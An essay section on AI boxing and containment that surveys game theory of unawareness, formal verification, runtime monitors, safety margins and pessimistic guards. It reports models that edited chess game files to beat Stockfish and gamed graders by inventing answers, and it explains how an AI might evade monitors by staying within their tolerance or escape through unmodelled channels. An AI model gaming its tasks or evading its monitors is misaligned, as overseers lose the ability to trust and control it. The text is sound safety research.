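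A proof that the attacker can't win sets P(X|A) to zero, so the first term disappears. The remaining term is the chance that the argument fails multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, which is the box formula with h·f in place of P(X|¬A). Ord and colleagues also divide soundness into three parts: an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations. Checking a proof by computer greatly reduces the risk of a mistake in the calculations, but the theory and the model can still be wrong.

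Their second "one in a thousand" is harder to apply to boxing. An asteroid doesn't search for mistakes in the astronomers' argument, so a catastrophe can remain very unlikely even if the argument is bad. Carlsmith notes that planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous but never try to look safer than they are, and he thinks computer security may be the closest parallel among familiar technologies. If an attacker searches for mistakes in the defenders' argument and is good at finding them, f could be close to 1.

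Ord and colleagues consider the objection that the whole exercise is hopeless because any argument might be flawed. They answer that two independent arguments are less likely to both fail than one is to fail alone. The defenders of the box could therefore put the computer inside a second barrier and prove that barrier safe from a different model. The two models have to be independent, because two teams working from the same wiring diagram would both miss any cable it left out.

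### Models that edited the game

Some AI systems that were losing at chess have edited the files that stored the game. In 2025, Bondarenko, Volk, Volkov and Ladish of Palisade Research published an experiment in which language models were losing to the chess engine Stockfish and had access to those files. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, edited the stored game or its surrounding files without prompting in a substantial fraction of trials. These models included OpenAI's o1-preview and o3 and DeepSeek R1. Two models not trained to reason this way, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted similar workarounds only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

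Stockfish had good replies to every legal chess move, but none of them could counter a change to the game file. The models' position was lost within the closed game of chess, but they could still win by acting in the open environment where it was played. The case illustrates a rich domain well, but it isn't evidence of strong uncontainability, because anyone who has seen a player move a piece while the opponent looks away would understand what the models did. A careful defender would have included changes to the files in the list of possible moves.

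Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, describe the chess experiment as a single toy setting. They built eight others, five of which involve no coding. In most of these settings, every model they tested exploited flaws in the task. In one, the model must complete a set of tasks and save the answers, but the file that describes one task is empty. The model also has information showing that a program will check only whether every task has an answer in roughly the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that an article it had to summarise was missing, read the checking program, and made up a summary.

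Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning, which trained them to reason by rewarding successful answers. The training raised the rate of this behaviour by between 32% and 170%. Letting a model give up on an impossible task, or telling it not to exploit particular features of its environment, reduced the rate considerably but not to zero.

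Both experiments fix the first two factors in the formula. The designers left the gap open on purpose or knew it was there, so c was 0 and h was 1, and the results measure only f. They measure f for easy exits, because Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues deliberately chose exploits that require little skill. The experiments therefore show that AI systems will use moves outside the intended game, but they can't show how often a box still has an exit after its designers tried to close them all.

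### Games whose players do not know all the moves

Game theorists have a formal account of this kind of ignorance. Earlier models could deal with a player who doesn't know the other side's cards or preferences, but assumed that every player knew which moves were possible. Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, drop that assumption. In one of their examples, one side in a war has a technology the other has never heard of, so it can make moves the other cannot consider.

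*Self-Confirming Games* (Schipper, 2017) describes a game in which the first player can do a job herself or delegate it to the second. If she delegates, he has three possible actions, but she knows of only two. She delegates because she expects to do better that way whichever of the two he picks. He takes the third, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her 0. She made no mistake in reasoning about the game she thought she was playing. Defenders who switch on a boxed AI because every exit they know of is shut may be in the same position.

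Once she has seen the third action, the first player would do the job herself. Schipper calls games like this "self-destroying", because playing them changes what the players think the game is. He proves that every finite game with unawareness has a process of rational play and discovery that ends in a stable state, in which play no longer reveals anything new. The players may still be unaware of some moves in that state. A box that has run for years without incident could be in such a state. The process also assumes that the players can lose and play again, which the guards may be unable to do.

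Never having thought of an exit is different from giving it a probability of zero. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2012) illustrates the difference with a decision maker who must choose between two policies after hearing from an honest expert, who shares her interests and would suffer heavily for lying. The expert recommends the policy that makes sense only in a state of the world she had not allowed for. If she had thought of that state and given it zero probability, she can work out that it must be the true one and change her mind. If she had never thought of it, she concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally and keeps to her original policy. In the same way, guards who have never thought of the maintenance cable could mistake a strange voltage reading for a faulty meter.

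Misjudging what the other side knows can also lead to worse results, even when both sides know every move. In Yossi Feinberg's *Games with Unawareness* (2020), Alice has a third action that she believes Bob doesn't know about. Bob knows about it, and knows that she thinks he doesn't. Each then chooses the best reply to what they expect the other to do. Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 1, although the full game has an equilibrium that gives them 2 each. A defender who relies on a secret tripwire takes the same risk if the AI has worked out that it is there.

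Players can also know that their list of moves is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual move", which stands for something the opponent might do but the player can't describe. The player guesses what would follow, which they compare to a chess program searching to a certain depth and then estimating the value of the position. A virtual move can make defenders more cautious, and in the example of the war it might encourage one side to seek peace. But defenders can't certify that they are safe unless they can show that every move it stands for is harmless. To show that, they would need a limit on the unknown moves, which is hard to establish in a rich domain.

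In Halpern and Rêgo's main framework, the mathematician who writes down the game knows all the moves, including those the players have missed, and so can say exactly what each player is unaware of. Nobody has a complete list of moves for a real box, so defenders can't use the theory to calculate c, though it does explain how sensible defenders can be caught out.

The theory also gives a reason to expect an attacker in a bad position to experiment. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models decision makers who realise that their picture of the world may be incomplete and that an action might reveal something new. They find the chance of a discovery attractive only when their known options offer little. An AI that loses with every move it knows has the most to gain from trying moves whose results it can't predict, and defenders who block all the known moves put it in that position.

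### A missing certificate is not a way out

The counter-reply shows that a proof fails to cover something, which makes c less than 1. It does not show that a particular box has an exit, because the attacker wins only if h and f are also above zero.

The chess ending from the first section shows the difference. With Black to move, the lone king on c8 was lost against White's king on c6 and queen on h7, but an extra black rook on h1 would have won. Suppose the list instead left out a black pawn on a7. The proof is again incomplete, because it omits the pawn's two possible moves, but Black still loses, because White answers either one with checkmate by moving the queen to c7. Someone who knows only that the list left out a piece can't tell which of these positions is on the board.

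Physical connections can also be useless. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, a fuller version of Yudkowsky's entry, returns to the pebble whose gravity pulls on the Moon. The pull is real, but it seems impossible to use, because we think an AI couldn't isolate any part of the effect that it could control. So not every effect is a move, even though everything affects everything else. Defenders still need a reason to believe that a given effect is unusable, as they have for the pebble's gravity.

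The air conditioner example is also less alarming when the attacker is confined. A modern engineer locked in an eleventh-century dungeon would know about refrigeration and much else that the jailers didn't, but would have no compressor or electricity. Superior knowledge helps a prisoner only if the prisoner has the means to use it. How reassuring this is depends on what the prisoner can reach, and an AI is confined in a computer, which is far more complicated than a stone room. The example shows that unrecognisable strategies exist in some domains. To apply it to a boxed AI, Yudkowsky would need to show that the AI has the means to carry one out, just as the optimists would need to show that it doesn't.

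Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the argument again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to support their prediction that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, partly by strategies that no human can currently anticipate. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's story, an AI gets past one obstacle after another, and Kraus considers that run of successes far from guaranteed. For example, better security at an AI company might prevent the AI from stealing a copy of itself, and better security at biological laboratories might prevent it from starting a pandemic. Each obstacle lowers f if the AI has to get past all of them, but closing the known routes lowers f much less if the AI can choose among many, including some that nobody has thought to guard.

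## The case for formal verification: build systems whose every permitted action is covered by a proof

Defenders design the box that confines an AI, so they could build it to allow only a short list of moves, even though nobody designed the rest of the world that way. If they used only parts that can do nothing beyond what somebody has proved safe, they would have the list that Yudkowsky thinks they lack. Formal verification means proving that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Engineers have verified aircraft controllers and seL4, the core of an operating system, this way. The method's most ambitious advocates want to apply it to everything through which a dangerous AI could act.

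### No intelligence can do the impossible

However intelligent a machine becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something that is provably impossible. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases a programme for controlling AI on this fact. The programme also relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so finding a proof can take an enormous search, but checking it is quick and mechanical. One checker for Metamath, a language for formal proofs, has only 300 lines of code. Defenders could therefore let an untrusted AI write both a program and a proof that the program is safe, and trust only the checker.

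Software that comes with such a proof is called proof-carrying code, an idea George Necula put forward in 1998. Tegmark and Omohundro want hardware that runs only proof-carrying code. They describe terrorists who use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the DNA synthesis machines, the drones and the chips running the AI would operate only with a proof of safety. People would write the specifications with help from AI, and AI would write the programs and proofs. The programs would generally not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover a useful method and then express it as ordinary code.

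Their premise is true, but a proof shows only that an event is impossible in a mathematical description. The event is impossible for a physical chip only if the chip matches that description. Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that if no proof of safety exists, malicious AIs will very likely find the vulnerabilities. That doesn't follow from the lack of a proof alone, for the same reason that leaving a pawn off the list didn't save Black in the chess ending.

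The specification can also be weaker than intended. Tegmark and Omohundro think it is quite easy to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, but a lock that opens only for the right code meets this specification even if the code is easy to guess. They report that for 15 years the code protecting US nuclear missiles from unauthorised launch was eight zeros.

### A model, a specification and a verifier

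The two later joined a larger group that generalized the approach and named it guaranteed safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model, or a bound on the probability that it fails to.

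For a self-driving car, the world model would include the road, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers, and the specification would be a rulebook for driving. The verifier would have to show that the car obeys the rulebook in every situation the model allows. This arrangement confines the AI, which can't act until the verifier has checked the proof and approved its output.

The definition of guaranteed safe AI includes a coverage condition, which requires the world model to include all potential future effects that matter to the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the model should overestimate what can happen where feasible. Including moves that the attacker can't really make makes the proof harder to find, but the proof still applies to the real system because the coverage condition forbids only omissions. They suggest modelling people this way. Nobody can predict exactly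 what a pedestrian will do, so the model can contain a set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must check the specification against each one.

A model may still be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how this weakens a guarantee. Suppose the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved the AI safe for n steps. The AI then meets the specification in the real world with a probability of at least

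(1−ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a thousand, this gives about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying an AI for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. But for a boxed AI, ε has to hold whatever the AI chooses to do. An error rate measured when nobody was looking for the model's weak points could be far too low.

Critics object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee is weaker where the model is less reliable. An AI that could reliably carry out complicated plans would show that accurate models are possible. And every way of making AI safe depends on beliefs about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit.

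The second answer doesn't account for the defenders' need for a model that covers every escape route, when an attacker needs one that is accurate along only a single route. The third answer is right, and it is a good reason to write assumptions down. But it shows only that formal verification is no worse off than other approaches, which falls short of the guarantee in the programme's name.

### What became of the programme

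ARIA, a British government research agency, has put £59 million into this approach through a programme designed by Dalrymple. The programme's first plan, published in early 2024, was to demonstrate AI doing valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

AI advanced faster than the plan assumed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the agency cancelled a phase that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI for the work, because he expected general-purpose models to acquire many of the necessary skills soon anyway. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, reports in the revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that £18 million has moved from training models to building tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international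 agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. According to its web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that companies might keep high-risk AI from becoming openly available. A gatekeeper can't contain an AI that people can run without it, so ARIA has turned to strengthening the systems that such an AI might attack. Its 2026 funding call invited some teams to build and verify security-critical components and others to test them as an adversary would. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and water systems. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, ARIA later began accepting applications to build and verify components on a rolling basis. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

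Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect AI to take over much of the work of writing proofs. According to Ammann, as proofs become easy to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine carefully.

### Containment verification, step by step

Moon and Varshney apply formal verification to software that contains a language model. The model produces only text, and the software around it, called an agentic framework, turns that text into actions such as reading a file or running a tool. They verify a small framework called PocketFlow, but not the model itself, using Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker.

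They first replace the AI with an oracle, a procedure declared without any code. The declaration specifies only that the oracle returns an action on the framework's list. PocketFlow's list has four kinds of action. Because the declaration doesn't specify how the oracle chooses, the checker accepts a proof only if it holds for every possible choice.

The next step is to build a simplified model of the framework. When the model is in state ŝ and receives action a, it emits an event ê and moves to a new state ŝ′. The event is either an effect on the outside world or "no effect", which records that the framework rejected the action. A policy, Π₀, defines which steps are acceptable. PocketFlow's policy allows the AI to read files only inside its assigned workspace, call only approved tools, and take only a limited number of steps. The checker confirms that the model satisfies the policy for every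 sequence of actions.

The real software is more detailed than this model, so Moon and Varshney must connect the two. They do this with a refinement proof, which shows that the model can match everything the software does. Write s and e for the software's states and events, Π for its policy, and ŝ ~ s when a state of the model corresponds to a state of the software. The proof has to establish three things:

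1. The two start in corresponding states: ŝ₀ ~ s₀.
2. Suppose ŝ ~ s, and the software answers an action a by emitting e and moving to s′. Then the model can answer the same action by emitting a corresponding event ê and moving to some ŝ′ with ŝ′ ~ s′.
3. If the model's step is acceptable, so is the software's: Π₀(ŝ, a, ê, ŝ′) ⇒ Π(s, a, e, s′).

The soundness theorem states that the software then obeys its policy at every step, whatever actions the AI chooses. If A is the set of all actions of the declared type, then

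∀a₀, a₁, a₂, … ∈ A ∀i : Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁)

The first condition guarantees that the software and the model start in corresponding states. The second guarantees that each time the AI chooses an action, the model has a matching step that ends in a state corresponding to the software's. Repeating this for each action produces a complete run of the model with exactly the AI's actions. Every step of that run is acceptable because the checker has covered every sequence of actions. The third condition then implies that every step the software takes is acceptable too.

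In the formula for a lost chess position, a "there exists" followed each "for every", because the defender still had to find a reply. With a verified program, the defenders have already chosen all their replies by writing the program, and the proof shows that those replies are good enough. So the theorem covers the actual defender, as a box requires.

The AI's intelligence doesn't appear in the theorem because the AI affects the software only through the actions it sends. A highly intelligent AI chooses those actions from the same set A as a random number generator would. Careful planning may produce a sequence nobody would have thought of, but the proof already covers it, so within the interface Moon and Varshney have the defence the optimists hoped for.

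Language models also wrote the specifications and proofs in a pipeline that Moon and Varshney built and ran four times on two small applications. Dafny accepted every final proof, and each path through the software took no more than 2.5 seconds to check.

### What effect exclusivity assumes

The theorem is about events in a description of PocketFlow. It applies to the running system only if effect exclusivity holds, which is the coverage condition applied to the interface.

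One way the assumption can fail is for an effect to bypass the interface. Besides bugs in the underlying layers, Moon and Varshney mention direct calls to the programming language and open access to files or the network. They advise running the framework inside a sandbox to catch such cases, but engineers usually test and audit sandboxes rather than prove them correct. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a recently disclosed flaw that had been in the Linux operating system for nearly a decade and could give an attacker greater privileges.

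The model can also misrepresent an effect that passes through the interface. Suppose a file inside the workspace is a link to a secret file elsewhere. If the model identifies files only by their addresses, reading the link would count as permitted, and the AI would get the secret.

The trusted base of a proof is everything the proof relies on without proving it. Here it includes the policy, the Dafny checker and compiler, and the rules for matching events to effects. It also includes the code that turns the AI's raw output into an action of the declared type, so the output passes through unverified code before it reaches the verified part. That code is small and people can review it closely, but a flaw in it could give the AI a move that is not in A.

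Moon and Varshney argue that their assumption, unlike those behind AI training methods, doesn't become weaker as AI improves. This is true of the assumption itself, since the prisoner's intelligence doesn't affect whether there is a maintenance cable in the wall. But f, the chance that the attacker finds and uses an exit that exists, rises with intelligence.

The theorem's value also depends on which actions are in A. If A includes "run any command", the proof shows only that the AI's commands go through the proper channel, and the AI can still do anything a command can do. Similarly, a rule that the AI may call only approved tools doesn't limit what those tools do.

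One of the test runs shows that a specification can pass every check without restricting anything. Moon and Varshney supplied a template with fields for recording the AI's sensitive actions, but the second application's actions didn't fit those fields. When the language model writing the specification could see the application's code, it left the relevant field empty. A rule such as "every recorded action is permitted" is automatically true if nothing is recorded, so the specification passed three quality tests and Dafny accepted the proof, although the rule placed no limit on what the application did. When Moon and Varshney hid the code from the language model, it used one of the template's fields to stand for the missing action, which gave the rule something to restrict. Hiding the code helped in this case, but they conclude that the pipeline needs an additional test for empty rules.

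### Moving the problem into the model

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, likes formal verification but thinks some advocates expect too much from it. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he argues that proving something about a world model doesn't solve the problem; "you've just moved it around a bit", because somebody must still show that the model matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem.

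Moon and Varshney's proof moves the problem, but it also makes it smaller. Before the proof, an AI might have escaped through a mistake in PocketFlow's own rules. Now the defenders can concentrate on the interface and what lies beneath it. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that even a small language model has billions of numerical parameters, far too many for verification tools to handle usefully. That is a serious difficulty for proving that the AI itself is harmless, but containment verification avoids it by assuming nothing about the AI.

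Hatfield-Dodds's objection is strongest where the surroundings are hardest to describe. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to make a sequence only if it comes with a proof that it is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds compares this to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't be enough, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge, because whether a molecule is toxic also depends on facts about human cells. Somebody would have to measure those facts in enough detail to start the calculation.

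Defenders of the programme can fall back on narrower specifications, such as Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal for a synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. Engineers could plausibly build that. But it would protect only against the pathogens its designers had in mind, and the coverage condition requires protection against ones they hadn't thought of as well.

Existing practice falls short of proving safety in the real world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check that its onboard software would run as designed. Nobody proved that the rover would land safely, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Makers of self-driving cars also verify parts of their systems, but they don't offer a proof that the car will never crash, although such a proof would be worth a lot of money.

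A proof about a physical device also needs evidence that the device is the one described. A buyer can check every line of a proof about a synthesiser without learning whether the machine on the bench has an extra circuit. Inspecting the machine thoroughly might mean taking it apart. Ammann lists providing this evidence among ARIA's open problems, since people who didn't do the verification need a reason to believe that the proof applies to their system.

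### The bug in somebody else's server

Other people's systems cause trouble even when everything involved is software. Suppose a boxed AI is allowed to send ordinary queries to another company's database server. The server has a bug that nobody knows about, and a certain series of individually innocent queries triggers it and gives the sender control of the machine. The defenders want to prove that their AI will never send such a series.

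Defenders would find it hard even to specify what to prove. They could forbid every query, which is safe but makes the AI less useful. They could instead forbid "anything that triggers a bug in the server", but defining that exactly would require the code of the server and of every other system the queries might reach. A proof that a program can't harm other systems therefore concerns code the defenders have never seen, unlike a proof that the program itself resists attack, which concerns code they have.

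The action set in the coverage condition contains the queries, but they are represented only as harmless requests for data, without the feature that makes them dangerous. Moon and Varshney's theorem could hold for every query, and the AI could still take over the server.

Omohundro replies to this kind of criticism that engineers could design servers, chips and networks from the start so that their safety is provable, and defenders wouldn't need to verify existing systems. Similarly, programmers can write programs that come with a proof that they stop, even though no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop. The company with the faulty database would replace it with a verified one, and the AI's queries would then reach only software with proven behaviour.

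Defenders can satisfy the coverage condition either by adding to the model until it includes everything the attacker can do, or by removing things the attacker can do until the model includes what is left. Omohundro's reply relies on the second method. It is persuasive for a box that defenders build from scratch, but helps much less when the AI's output reaches a world full of older systems. Omohundro accepts that the changeover could be very hard, because older systems would stay open to attack until somebody replaced them. His final arrangement would require all AIs to run on a single proven infrastructure, and he considers an AI hiding outside it a potentially huge problem. He also holds that known physics is complete enough to support such proofs, which his critics dispute.

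### Checking the model while the system runs

Engineers who can't prove that a model is right can at least watch for signs that it is wrong. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, describe a way to build monitors that do this, and they prove the monitors themselves correct. Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. The tank holds at most m litres and currently contains x. A controller sets the flow of water, f, and runs again after at most ε seconds. (This ε is a length of time and has no connection with the error probability above.) The tank is safe until the next decision if the controller obeys

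f ≤ (m − x)/ε

If a 100-litre tank holds 95 litres and its controller makes a decision at least every ten seconds, the controller may let in up to half a litre per second, because at worst the tank will be exactly full when the controller runs again.

The proof assumes that only the chosen flow changes the water level. A ModelPlex monitor tests this assumption by comparing successive measurements. Suppose the controller sets a flow of half a litre per second, and ten seconds later the tank contains 98 litres when it should contain 100. The tank hasn't overflowed, but the measurement doesn't match the model, so the safety proof no longer applies to what happens next. The monitor then triggers a fallback action, which might be to close the inlet.

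*Slow Down, Move Over*, a study of a safety model for self-driving cars, sets out the logic compactly. The engineers first prove

A → [α]P

which means that if the system starts in a state satisfying A, every run of the model α ends in a state satisfying P. While the system is running, the monitor checks whether the model could have led from the earlier measured state, ω, to the later one, ν. If it could, and ω satisfied A, then ν satisfies P. As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) puts it, the real state inherits the safety proof. The engineers don't need to show that the model is right everywhere, only that it fits what has happened so far.

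Dalrymple and colleagues want guaranteed safe AI to have monitors of this kind and a backup system that can take over safely, because switching off a self-driving car's controller on the motorway, for example, would itself be dangerous.

Monitors have limits even when nobody is attacking. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee the fallback will work only if reality stays within a known distance of the model. If reality can be arbitrarily far from the model, the monitor still detects a mismatch at its next measurement, but the fallback is only a best effort. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) addresses cases where no sensor can measure the quantities that determine whether the model is accurate, so the monitor has to infer them from others.

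A monitor also has to act in time. It can replace a bad command before it takes effect, but it can't undo a collision. Mitsch and Platzer therefore have a car's monitor check the stopping distance, which gives a warning while braking still helps. A monitor can't recall a message that has left a box either, so it would have to recognise the attempt in advance. For an exit that nobody has modelled, it has no equivalent of the stopping distance to check.

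A monitor does have one advantage over the guards who mistook a strange voltage for a faulty meter, because it triggers the fallback whenever a measured quantity stops fitting the model, even if nobody can think of a cause. An AI using the maintenance cable would set it off if the signal disturbed something the monitor measures. But real sensors are noisy, so the monitor's designers have to allow some tolerance to keep it from triggering the fallback all the time. Unlike water, an AI that knew about the monitor could deliberately stay within that tolerance.

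## The case for conservative margins: protect against more than the known attacks

A monitor's tolerance for noise gives the AI some room to hide. Defenders can give themselves a margin too, by making a box much stronger than they estimate it needs to be. People who argue for such conservative margins accept that they may have missed some attacks. They expect some of their estimates to be wrong, as chess experts were about handicaps, and want the box to hold anyway.

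### Safety factors and key lengths

A safety factor in structural engineering is the load that would break a part divided by the largest load anyone expects it to carry. Suppose an engineer expects a beam to carry at most 10 tonnes and chooses one that breaks at 20, a safety factor of 2. If the load turns out 30% heavier than expected and the steel 25% weaker, the beam carries 13 tonnes and can bear 15, so it holds. The engineer didn't have to foresee either problem. But the factor covers only problems that amount to more load or less strength, and engineers choose it on the assumption that nobody is looking for the beam's weakest point.

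Cryptographers expect people to look for better attacks, so they choose very large margins. A cipher has n bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the work. A computer testing a trillion keys a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every 128-bit key. If someone made the search a million times faster, the cipher would lose 20 bits of security, but the search would still take ten trillion years. If someone found a shortcut that halved the number of bits, the same computer could break the cipher in about seven months. Doubling the key length would then restore the original margin.

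Cryptographers are therefore also assuming that the work required for attacks nobody has found yet will rise steeply with key length.

### Errors of degree and errors of kind

Defenders make an error of degree when a known attack takes fewer resources or is stronger than they thought, and an error of kind when the successful attack is missing from their model.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State collapsed in 1940 because its designers had overlooked a way it could fail. They had allowed for the steady push of winds much stronger than the roughly 65 km/h wind that brought it down, but they hadn't considered that the deck's twisting could draw energy from the wind and grow until the deck broke up.

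For a box, an error of degree concerns a move in the defenders' action set, while an error of kind breaks the coverage condition. A larger margin is designed to help with errors of degree, but it can also stop an attack nobody foresaw if it makes that attack harder too. For example, thicker metal shielding around a boxed computer weakens every radio signal, including one from a circuit that nobody thought could transmit, but it doesn't stop signals sent through a maintenance cable in the wall.

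The security margin of LEA, a cipher for small devices, has protected it against a new method of attack. LEA scrambles data in 24 rounds, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found one that needs fewer than 2³⁰ texts and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. The designers chose 24 rounds without knowing of this method, and the extra rounds still protect the full cipher from it. The same model made the best attack on seven of the ten rounds of AES-128, the most widely used cipher of its type, 200 to 800 times faster. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, and it doesn't break the full cipher.

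### An agent that expects the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an AI agent designed to be cautious about unforeseen events. The agent has a set of world-models, each of which predicts what it will observe and how much reward it will get after any action. It assigns each model a prior probability and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose a plan, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. When it sees too little to gain from acting on its own, it can ask a mentor, who may be human, to choose the action.

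Let E be any event that has never happened, μ the true world-model and w(μ) its prior weight. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with a probability of at least

1 − (1−β)/(c_E · w(μ))

the agent never causes E for the first time. E can happen only if the mentor takes the action that brings it about. Here c_E is a positive constant that depends on E. The designers don't have to know what E is, or be able to describe it.

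The proof relies on a "doom model", which agrees with reality until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the doom model's prior weight divided by the true model's. No observation can distinguish the two models until E happens, so the ratio of their weights stays at c_E. The true model's weight rarely falls far below its starting value, so the doom model's weight rarely does either. If β is close enough to 1, the doom model stays among those the agent considers, and any plan that causes E has a worst case of zero. The agent then prefers another plan or calls the mentor.

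Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01 and the doom model 0.001. With β = 0.99999, the agent respects the precedent with a probability of at least 1 − 0.00001/0.001, or 99%. With β = 0.99, the agent considers 99% of its beliefs, but the formula gives −9, which guarantees nothing, so the agent can still be far too bold.

The theorem has three main assumptions. The true model must be in the set, because otherwise w(μ) is zero and no value of β gives a guarantee. The set must also contain every model up to some level of computational complexity, and a program within that level must be able to recognise E from the agent's history. Finally, real rewards must never fall below some fixed positive amount.

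Cohen and Hutter can make the first assumption hard to violate by including every world a computer could simulate in the set. The set then contains a world with the maintenance cable, although nobody thought of it. But no computer could do the necessary calculations in general, and each world gets only a tiny share of the prior weight. If the true world starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, then 1−β has to be smaller still. Cohen and Hutter answer that the mentor could act alone for a long time before the agent took over, which would raise the true world's weight.

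The theorem has a more basic limit for boxing, because it describes an AI designed to be pessimistic, which would have no reason to attempt an unprecedented escape. People usually build a box because they don't know the AI's aims, and an AI with unknown aims may not be pessimistic.

### A guard that follows the worst plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, build the pessimism into a guard that can check any AI's proposed actions. They imagine a committee in which one member has the correct theory of the world, but nobody knows which. If the committee acts on its members' highest estimate of harm, it can't underestimate the danger. The guard likewise uses the highest estimate among the theories that the evidence hasn't made too implausible.

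The simpler theorem applies when the observations are independent draws from one fixed source. For a proposed action, the guard multiplies each theory's current probability by the chance of harm it predicts, and selects the theory with the largest product. After enough observations, the true chance of harm is no higher than that theory's prediction. The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. It also doesn't apply to a boxed AI that chooses each action based on earlier ones, because the resulting observations aren't independent.

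A second theorem allows for this. The guard ranks the theories by current probability and keeps a theory if it holds at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those above it. Let P\* be the prior probability of the true theory. If α is less than δ·P\*, then with a probability of at least 1−δ, at every step and for every action,

true chance of harm ≤ the highest chance predicted by any theory the guard keeps

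Suppose an AI asks to send a long message through a filter, and the guard has three theories about the filter:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| The filter works | 90% | 0.1% |
| The filter makes occasional mistakes | 9% | 2% |
| The filter fails on long messages | 1% | 60% |

Averaged over the theories, the chance of harm is 0.87%, so a guard that accepted risks of up to 1% would let the message through. If each theory had a prior probability of at least 10% and the defenders want the bound to hold with 95% probability, α must be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. With α = 0.004, the guard keeps all three theories, the bound is 60%, and it blocks the message. With α = 0.05, it drops the third theory and the bound falls to 2%, but the theorem then guarantees less than a 50% chance that the bound holds.

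If the real danger is the maintenance cable and none of the theories includes it, lowering α doesn't help, because that only admits less probable theories from the same list. The true theory then has a prior probability of zero, so no α meets the theorem's condition.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a simulated ten-armed gambling machine that explodes if a reward is too high. The agent knows that one of 1,024 possible rules determines the average rewards, and it initially considers each rule equally likely. Even though the true rule is always among these candidates, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005. With α near zero, the guard rejected almost every action, so the machine seldom exploded but the agent earned little. Explosions were common with α near 1, when the guard rejected few actions. Even a guard that knew the true rule allowed many explosions when it accepted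 a 10% risk per action, because taking that risk 25 times leads to an explosion about 93% of the time.

In practice, the guard would probably need a neural network to estimate these probabilities. Bengio and colleagues consider it an open problem to ensure that the AI proposing the actions hasn't learned to find loopholes in that estimate. The attacks on KataGo are a reason to take this problem seriously.

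### If the true theory is missing

Bengio and colleagues remark that their simpler convergence result can be adapted when the true theory isn't on the list. Probability then concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to the truth, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. This is useful for forecasting more of the same data but much less useful for a box, because a theory without the cable predicts everything perfectly until somebody uses the cable. The evidence can therefore make the guard increasingly confident in a theory that is wrong about the one event the guard needs to predict.

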